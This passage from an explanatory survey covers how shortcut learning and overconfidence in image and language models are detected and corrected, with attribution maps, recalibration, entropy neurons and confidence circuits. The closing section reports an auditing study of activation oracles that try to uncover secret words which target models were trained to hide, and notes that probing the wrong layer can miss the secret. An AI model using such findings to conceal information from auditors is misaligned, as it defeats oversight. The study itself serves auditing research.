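- Concept activation, in the form of a method known as TCAV. The user supplies example images of a concept, such as stripes, and TCAV estimates how much that concept affects the score for a class.
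- Influence functions, which rank training images by how much they affected a particular prediction.

Adebayo and colleagues compared each attribution method's heatmaps with an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag. They treated a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the similarity for images that contained the tag, first for models that relied on the tag and then for models that did not.

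| Method | Hand X-rays: reliant / not reliant | Knee X-rays: reliant / not reliant | Dogs: reliant / not reliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag whether the model relied on it or ignored it. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in the model that ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to run a test, such as cutting the tag out, but it doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut.

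### Cues that nobody suspects

The explanation methods did worse when the investigator did not know what to look for, which Adebayo and colleagues simulated with images that lacked the cue. A heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so the investigator has to notice something odd elsewhere in the heatmap.

Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar the heatmaps of normal models were to those of models that relied on the shortcut on these images, since an investigator couldn't notice a difference if the heatmaps were very similar. In the tag experiments, similarity was between 0.64 and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. It was between 0.32 and 0.42 for the other three methods, which is only weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the heatmaps from those methods did differ between the models. But an investigator usually has one model and no normal version to compare it with, and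 an unusual heatmap of an untagged image doesn't reveal that the missing cue is a tag.

TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes only if the user supplied examples of them. When Adebayo and colleagues gave it only medical concepts, they found no statistically significant difference between its results for models that relied on a shortcut and its results for normal models. Influence functions ranked more tagged training images near the top when the model relied on the tag, but the user had to start with the right kind of test image.

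The blurred background was hard to detect even for investigators who knew about it. Neither attribution methods nor TCAV detected it well, perhaps because a blur isn't a separate object that a heatmap can outline.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model. Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings of the classifier that relied on a shortcut.

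| Explanation shown | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only TCAV combined with a warning led them to reject the classifier. With influence functions, the median rating was 3 for both this classifier and a normal one, so that caution did not help people tell them apart.

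The test with cue-free images is demanding. A fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag, so anyone who looked at enough heatmaps was likely to see some, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tags without suspecting them beforehand. Adebayo and colleagues' results matter most for cues that are rare in the images an investigator inspects, or that have no clear outline.

### Reversing the chest-drain shortcut

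Kina and Petersen tested a shortcut that already existed in medical data. They chose training X-rays so that 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and 75% of patients without a collapsed lung did not, as in the earlier arithmetic. They then tested the network separately on cases that fit the shortcut and cases that reversed it.

They measured performance with AUROC, the AUC described earlier, applied here to ill and well patients instead of right and wrong answers. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the shares of ill and well patients that a model flags as the threshold for flagging is lowered. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen well one, so a value below 0.5 means that the well patient scores higher more often than the ill one.

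The network's AUROC was 0.995 when only the ill patients had drains, but 0.226 when only the well patients did, which means a well patient with a drain usually got a higher score than an ill patient without one. Kina and Petersen then recalibrated the scores of patients with and without drains to the same base rate, using a separate curve for each group. AUROC became 0.73 on both sets of cases.

An invented example shows how this can work. Suppose the base rates are 75% for patients with drains and 25% for the others, and the correction moves both to 50%:

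| Patient | Original probability of illness | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, with drain | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Well, with drain | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Ill, no drain | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Well, no drain | 0.05 | 0.14 |

In the reversed cases, the ill patient without a drain originally scores 0.40 and the well patient with a drain scores 0.60, which is the wrong order. The correction changes these scores to 0.67 and 0.33, which puts them in the right order. The correction never changes the order of two patients in the same group, so it works here only because the ill patient in each group already had a higher score than the well one. If the network had used only the drain, the correction would have moved every score to 0.50, and the AUROC would have been 0.5.

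An AUROC of 0.73 therefore implies that the network's scores contained information about illness beyond whether a drain was present. Kina and Petersen conclude that the network's internal representation still contained diagnostic features, and that the main problem was that the final classification layer gave the drain too much weight.

Their tests with two medical image models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, support this conclusion. They froze the encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained only a small two-layer classifier on top. According to the models' documentation, neither encoder had been trained on this dataset, so learning the drain shortcut could not have erased anything from their representations. For MedImageInsight, recalibration raised AUROC on the reversed cases from 0.64 to 0.90 but lowered it on the others from 0.90 to 0.73. The model now ranked the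 reversed cases better than the others, which suggests that the correction went too far and made a drain evidence against illness.

The experiment has several limits:

- The test set had only 100 images, or 25 for each combination of illness and drain. By a standard formula, an AUROC of 0.73 based on 25 ill and 25 well patients has a standard error of about 0.07. The rise from 0.226 is far too large to be chance, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.87.
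- Because the correction requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, it can't be used for shortcuts that nobody has identified.
- Another classifier supplied most of the drain labels. Its own AUROC was 0.84 on 60 images, and Kina and Petersen kept only the X-rays on which it was most certain. Drains that are hard to see may give different results.
- The information that survived may not all be diagnostic. Another feature that accompanies illness, such as the patient's position, could also have separated ill from well patients within each group.

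Recalibration also lowered AUROC from 0.995 to 0.73 on the cases that fit the shortcut. The corrected model would rank patients less accurately at a hospital where drains still accompanied collapsed lungs, although the hospital might prefer a model that can find patients who haven't been treated yet.

### Failure on a challenge set

Poor performance on a challenge set, a test set designed so that a shortcut gives the wrong answer, can mean that the shortcut outweighed other evidence the model had, or that the model had no other evidence. In the chest-drain experiment, the recalibrated scores show that the network had learned something about collapsed lungs, although a researcher who saw only the AUROC of 0.226 might conclude that it had learned nothing.

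T5's 55.1% accuracy on HANS has the same two explanations. The score shows that the model's answers did not depend enough on sentence structure, but it does not show whether the model could represent that structure.

A further test is to apply a correction too simple to teach the task and see whether performance recovers. Kina and Petersen's recalibration fits only one smooth curve per group to the existing scores, so it can't teach the network anything about lungs. Retraining a final layer is less conclusive because the layer has many more weights and could learn new combinations of features from the retraining data.

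A failed correction doesn't prove that the network lacks the relevant information either. Kina and Petersen also tried deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on a small, group-balanced dataset. On the reversed cases, it reached an AUROC of only 0.45, still slightly worse than guessing. Recalibrating the original network's scores gave an AUROC of 0.73 on the same cases.

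## Experiments that intervene inside the model

Kina and Petersen's recalibration changed a network's scores after the network computed them. Researchers can also change the parts of a network that compute the scores to test where its confidence comes from. Most recent work of this kind uses language models.

A language model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the text, and every layer adds to that vector. Attention heads copy information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one token at a time, and each of their neurons adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by how strongly the neuron responds. At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the last vector into logits. To test a component, a researcher can ablate it, which means replacing its output with zero, its average, or its output on another input. The researcher can also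 make a gentler change, called steering, by adding a chosen vector to the output or subtracting one.

### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in the last MLP layer change a model's confidence but rarely its answer. Gurnee et al. (2024) and Stolfo et al. (2024) call them entropy neurons. Their output vectors are large, but they raise or lower every token's logit by about the same amount. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so this direct effect cancels out.

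Entropy neurons work through layer normalization, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides the vector by its standard deviation. Suppose the part of the final vector that determines the logits has length 3, and the normalized vector gives two logits of 2 and 0, for a top probability of 0.88. An entropy neuron adds a part of length 4 at right angles to the first. The whole vector then has length 5, so after normalization the first part is three fifths as long as it would be without the neuron. The logits become 1.2 and 0, and the top probability falls to 0.77, the same effect as a temperature of 1.67.

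Researchers can find these neurons from a model's weights alone. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output vectors and kept the ten with the lowest value of

LogitVar(w) = Var( W w / (‖W‖ ‖w‖) )

Here w is the neuron's output vector and W is the unembedding matrix, with one row per token in the vocabulary. The expression in brackets is the cosine of the angle between w and each row. If the cosines are nearly equal, the neuron raises or lowers the logits of all tokens together.

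### GPT-2 without layer normalization

If entropy neurons depend on layer normalization, removing it should disable them. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues removed it from GPT-2, a family of older OpenAI language models, in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They replaced the standard deviation in each normalization step with a fixed number, one normalization step at a time, and fine-tuned the model between replacements so that it could adapt.

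Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, by fixing each neuron's input at its average, raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the model without normalization. This is good evidence that the neurons work through normalization.

The altered model was also more confident, as the average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Its ECE rose to 0.034. The paper gives the original ECE as 0.0019 with a 95% interval of 0.018 to 0.020. That estimate lies outside its own interval, so it is probably a misprint for 0.019. The ECE would then have risen by a factor of about 1.8, rather than the 18 implied by the printed figure.

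Baroni and colleagues suspect that the disabled neurons explain only part of this rise, because it was so large. Without normalization, the attention heads and MLP layers receive inputs that vary more in size, which could also distort confidence. Fine-tuning may contribute too. In a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalization, the three neurons had a smaller effect than in the original.

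Without this step, the largest model, GPT-2 XL, had an average loss of 130 on The Pile, a large and varied collection of text, compared with 2.44 for the original model. Its median loss was only 1.09, compared with 1.01, so a few sequences produced nearly all of the increase. Baroni and colleagues attribute the increase to extreme overconfidence on those sequences. After they removed sequences containing tokens that were absent from the fine-tuning data, the average loss was 2.40. The failure was therefore confined to unfamiliar text, and an evaluation on familiar text would have missed it.

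### Entropy neurons after post-training

The surveys found that post-training often changes a language model's calibration, and entropy neurons are an obvious candidate for the cause. Du, Li and colleagues compared five pairs of models, each a base model and a further-trained version. The two models in each pair shared eight to ten of their top ten entropy neurons. The shared neurons had also barely changed, with the ratio of a neuron's weight size to the logarithm of its LogitVar differing by less than 2% of its usual value in every pair.

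Du, Li and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that post-training leaves these neurons' weights almost unchanged. A neuron with the same weights can respond more or less strongly if its inputs from earlier layers change. Testing whether this explains the difference would require an intervention, such as giving the post-trained model's entropy neurons the activations they have in the base model and measuring how far its confidence moves back toward the base model's.

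### Swapping in another answer

While entropy neurons affect token probabilities, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components that make verbalized confidence too high. They tested two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on three sets of factual questions (PopQA, NQOpen and MMLU). Each model answered a question, then rated its confidence in that answer from 0 to 99.

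The researchers needed pairs of prompts that differed only in the answer, so that they could compare the model's internal activations on the two. For each question a model got wrong, they made a second prompt by replacing the model's answer with the correct one. For example, when asked "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", a model answered "architect". The second prompt showed it answering "politician" instead.

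A stated confidence can be any of 100 numbers, so they summarised the model's preference in one score:

score = average logit of six high numbers (70 to 99) − average logit of six low numbers (0 to 30)

Changes in this score followed changes in the stated confidence fairly closely, with correlations of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama. The true answer raised the score on some questions and made little difference on others. Zhao and colleagues kept the questions on which the score fell sharply, meaning the model was much more confident in its own wrong answer than in the true one.

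This comparison seems to isolate overconfidence, but a control experiment suggests that it isolates something broader. For Qwen on PopQA, the researchers also swapped in other answers:

| Answer swapped in | Example | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.50 |
| True answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

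The score fell by about as much when the new answer was wrong, or even absurd, as when it was right. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components they found respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is true.

The components might instead carry ordinary confidence in the model's own belief. If a model believes that Feilden was an architect, it should have low confidence in "politician", "priest" and "board game" alike. Its confidence in its own belief is misplaced on these questions because the researchers selected questions that the model got wrong. On questions where the true answer raised the score, the same search found ten entirely different components, which counts against this reading. But that search also covered only questions the model got wrong. A more direct test would be to swap answers on questions the model got right and see whether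 the same components respond.

### Finding the circuit and removing it

The search treats the model as a network of connections, each running from the output of one component to the input of a later one. Zhao and colleagues scored each connection with a version of integrated gradients:

importance of a→b = (a's output on the original prompt − a's output on the altered prompt) × average gradient of the score with respect to b's input

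The average covers five points between the two prompts. A connection gets a high value if component a behaves differently on the two prompts and the score is sensitive to what component b receives.

They called the 3,000 most important connections the circuit. This is about 0.6% of the 527,743 connections in Qwen and 0.4% of the 693,267 in Llama. They then removed the circuit and measured how much of the preference for high numbers remained.

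| Model | Questions | Score before | Score after removal | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 10.05 | 2.13 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NQOpen | 9.68 | 2.43 | 75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 4.79 | 1.23 | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NQOpen | 4.55 | 1.18 | 74% |

A score of 10.05 means that a typical high number is roughly 23,000 times as likely as a typical low one. At 2.13, it is about eight times as likely, so Qwen still leaned towards high confidence without the circuit, but far less strongly. The reverse test, which left only the circuit's connections in place, gave a consistent result, with the models recovering at least 70% of the difference in score between the two prompts. The removal test would be more convincing if it were compared with removing 3,000 randomly chosen connections, because enough damage of any kind could weaken a model's preference for high numbers.

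The circuit was similar across question sets. Eight of Qwen's ten most important components on PopQA were also in the top ten on NQOpen and MMLU. The circuit changed more when the researchers reworded the request for confidence. Six to eight of the ten components stayed the same under each of three other wordings.

The circuit is compact when counted in connections but less so when counted in components. Nine of Qwen's top ten components on PopQA are whole MLP layers, and the model has only 36, so the search narrowed the source of the signal to a quarter of the MLP layers plus one attention head. The components also overlap in function. Ablating them one at a time lowered the score by a total of about 20.3, but ablating all ten together lowered it by only 8.5.

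### Better calibration without resolution

Zhao and colleagues next used the top ten components to correct the models' stated confidence. For each component, they calculated the average difference v between its outputs on the original and altered prompts. When the model was about to state its confidence, they changed the component's output:

new output = output − α × v

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. The researchers intervened only in the second step, after the model had given its answer, so accuracy stayed the same. The table gives the results for Llama on PopQA. "Replacement by an average" means overwriting each component's output with its average on the altered prompts.

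| Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Steering, α = 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| Steering, α = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, α = 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Steering, α = 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |
| Replacement by an average | 0.018 | 0.161 |

How impressive an ECE of 0.020 is depends on how often the model was right, which we can estimate from another of the paper's results. The researchers also tried temperature scaling on the stated confidences, which left an ECE of 0.302. Temperature scaling can lower a stated confidence towards 50% but never below it. If it moved nearly all of the confidences close to 50%, the accuracy must have been about 0.50 − 0.30, or 20%.

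At that accuracy, a constant confidence of 20% would have a Brier score of 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, and steering at α = 0.6 gave 0.161. On this estimate, the intervention improved calibration but left almost no resolution.

Weaker steering was probably more useful. The Brier score at α = 0.5 was 0.146, better than a constant guess would get, even though the ECE was three times as high as at α = 0.6. The answers were the same at both strengths, so the uncertainty term of the Brier score was too, whatever the accuracy was. Calibration improved between 0.5 and 0.6 but the Brier score got worse, so the model must have lost resolution.

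Platt scaling, which needs no access to the model's internals, gave a lower ECE than the best steering in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report. On PopQA with Llama, its ECE was 0.008. Zhao and colleagues say they did not aim to outperform such methods, and they present the drop in ECE from steering as further evidence that the components cause overconfidence. This evidence is weak, because if the accuracy was about 20%, the average stated confidence was about 77%, and almost any change that lowered the stated confidence would have reduced the ECE. Steering with a random vector of the same size would show how much of the improvement depends on this direction.

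### Masking attention heads

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, looked for the source of overconfidence in attention heads. They measured confidence by option probabilities, so their results and those of Zhao and colleagues concern different outputs. Their method, CoCHI, has four steps:

1. Sort the model's answers into four classes, according to whether they are right or wrong and whether their confidence is at least 50% or lower.
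2. For each class, multiply every head's output by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, called a gate, and train the gates to preserve the model's answers. Do this once with a penalty that pushes gates towards 0 and once with one that pushes them towards 1. A head supports the class if its gate stays above 0.5 both times.
3. List the heads that support confident wrong answers, together with the heads that don't support confident right answers.
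4. Rank the listed heads by their gate values and set the output of the top few to zero for all questions.

The method used at most 40 example questions per dataset. To choose how many heads to mask, the researchers tried every number from one to 20 and picked the one with the lowest ECE, as long as accuracy fell by no more than 1%. For Llama-3.1-8B, they masked ten of its 1,024 heads.

On MMLU, Llama had an ECE of 0.049 with CoCHI and 0.057 with temperature scaling. The spreads between runs were 0.009 and 0.004, so the ranges overlap. CoCHI's lower ECE also depends on the 50% threshold that defines the four classes. Ren and colleagues tried five other thresholds, which gave ECEs from 0.056 to 0.071, and temperature scaling did better than four of the five. CoCHI had a clearer advantage in Brier score, with 0.174 compared with 0.194. However, its accuracy varied by about six points between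 runs while its Brier score varied by less than 0.001, and it is hard to see how both could be true.

Ren and colleagues also compared different ways of choosing which heads to mask. Guessing on these four-option questions would give 25% accuracy.

| Heads masked (Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU) | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| All heads that support confident wrong answers | 20.4% | 0.475 |
| All heads that don't support confident right answers | 23.9% | 0.152 |
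| Random heads, matched in number | 21.1% | 0.433 |
| The ten heads chosen by CoCHI | 61.2% | 0.049 |

Masking the heads in the first row cut accuracy from about 60% to below the level of guessing. Many of these heads must therefore contribute to right answers as well as confident errors. But masking random heads lowered accuracy almost as much, so the drop doesn't show that the heads tied to errors matter more for right answers than other heads do. It may only show that the model stops working when it loses so many heads.

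It is unclear how many heads the researchers masked in the random row. If they masked ten, CoCHI's choice of ten is far better than chance. If they masked as many as in the first row, the table has no fair comparison for CoCHI's ten.

Masking lowered confidence in the class of confident wrong answers and raised it in the class of unsure right answers. The increase was larger, about 0.10 on MMLU, although the method targets confident errors. If the classes were based on the unmasked model's confidences, regression to the mean could also explain both changes, because any random disturbance tends to lower confidences selected for being high and raise those selected for being low.

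### Signals spread over many features

Both circuit studies assume that a small set of components is responsible for overconfidence. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, report evidence that information about correctness is more spread out. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ablating any single feature had a negligible effect.

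They therefore trained a small network, called a probe, on the whole activation vector for each answer option. The probe predicts how much the model's probability for that option, p, should change. The ideal change is 1 − p for the right option and −p for the others. Suppose the model gives four options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, and the probe predicts changes of −0.20, +0.30, −0.05 and −0.05. The corrected probabilities are 0.30, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.05, so the answer changes from the first option to the second.

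Miao and colleagues report that the method raised accuracy by 10% and lowered ECE by 50% on average across three models with 7 billion parameters. On four question sets not used to train the probe, accuracy rose by 14% and ECE fell by 49% on average. The original models' activations must therefore have contained information about the right answer that their outputs did not reflect.

The negligible effect of single features is compatible with the circuit that Zhao and colleagues found. Miao and colleagues studied correctness, while Zhao and colleagues studied stated confidence and ablated whole MLP layers, each of which could contain thousands of weak features. Together, the studies make it unlikely that anyone will find a single neuron or feature to switch off.

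Other work suggests that stated confidence and correctness are represented almost separately inside a model. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) cites two recent studies. Yuan and colleagues found that a simple linear model could predict from a language model's activations whether its answer was right, but the language model's written confidence gave almost no indication of this. Miao and Ungar found that the direction in the activations for written confidence was almost unrelated to the direction for correctness. Basu and colleagues (2026) reported a similar problem on a clinical task.

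If so, lowering stated confidence for every answer can't make it informative, which fits the loss of resolution on PopQA. A repair would have to connect the stated number to the model's information about correctness. That information seems to survive post-training. Du, Li and colleagues calculated the average difference between a base model's activations on true and false statements. They then used this difference to classify statements as true or false in the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, with 81% to 99% accuracy on six sets of statements.

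### Confidence circuits and shortcuts

Finding where a model computes its confidence doesn't show whether the model reached its answer by doing the task or by using a shortcut. Entropy neurons, for example, scale the logits that the rest of the model has produced, so they would lower the confidence of an answer based on word matching in the same way as one based on sentence structure.

The circuit for stated confidence has the same limitation. Zhao and colleagues repeated their search on the same questions to find the connections that produce the answer. The two circuits shared only about three of their ten most important components. The confidence circuit therefore leaves out most of the computation that produced the answer, which is where a shortcut would operate.

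CORAL's probe reads information about the answer, but it might have learned a shortcut. Writers of multiple-choice tests may word the right option more carefully or make it longer than the others, and a probe could learn to detect this. Such habits can be common to many tests, so good results on new question sets would not rule out this shortcut. Training the same probe on activations from the answer options without the questions would show how much of its success depends on wording.

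Researchers could directly test whether the confidence components carry information about a shortcut by planting one like those of Adebayo and colleagues. They could train a language model on questions in which an irrelevant word usually accompanies one answer, and confirm that the model relies on the word. They could then run the model with and without the word and transfer only the confidence components' activations from one run to the other. If stated confidence changed, those components would carry information about the word. If it didn't, the word would affect confidence by some other route or not at all. None of the studies in this section planted a shortcut.

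### Calibration of tools that read activations

Another approach uses an activation oracle, a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. An auditor could ask it which feature of the input the other model relied on, but would need to know how far to trust the answer.

Torrielli and colleagues tested this on a task with known answers. Each target model had been trained to hint at one of 20 secret words without ever writing it. The oracle received a target model's activations and had to name the word. Four oracles, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, named the correct word between 17% and 65% of the time. For each oracle, the researchers collected 6,000 samples with each of five confidence measures.

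Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal on any of the four. In one example, the secret word was "blue", and the largest Qwen oracle reported 100% confidence both for the right word and for a wrong one. On average, this oracle's stated confidence was higher when it was wrong. Measuring agreement between 20 samples worked much better, giving 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one in the same example. This was the best-calibrated method when the oracle answered in free text, and labelled examples for only five secret words were enough to tune the sampling temperature.

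Forced choice, in which the researchers calculated the oracle's probability for each of the 20 candidate words, separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other methods. It also raised every oracle's accuracy, and more than doubled it for one. In free text, vague words such as "secret" take up some of the probability that would otherwise go to the hidden word.

An oracle's failure to find something is weak evidence that it isn't there. The largest Qwen oracle named the right word 6% of the time when given activations from halfway through the target model, and 41% of the time when given activations from three quarters of the way through. An auditor who looked only at the middle layer might have concluded that the model had no secret.

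Forced choice can also miss shortcuts, because it works only if the right answer is on the list. The candidates' probabilities always add up to 1, so an oracle can give one candidate high confidence even when all are wrong. An auditor would have to think of the source tag or the chest drain before the oracle could choose it, and TCAV had the same problem with cues that nobody suspected.
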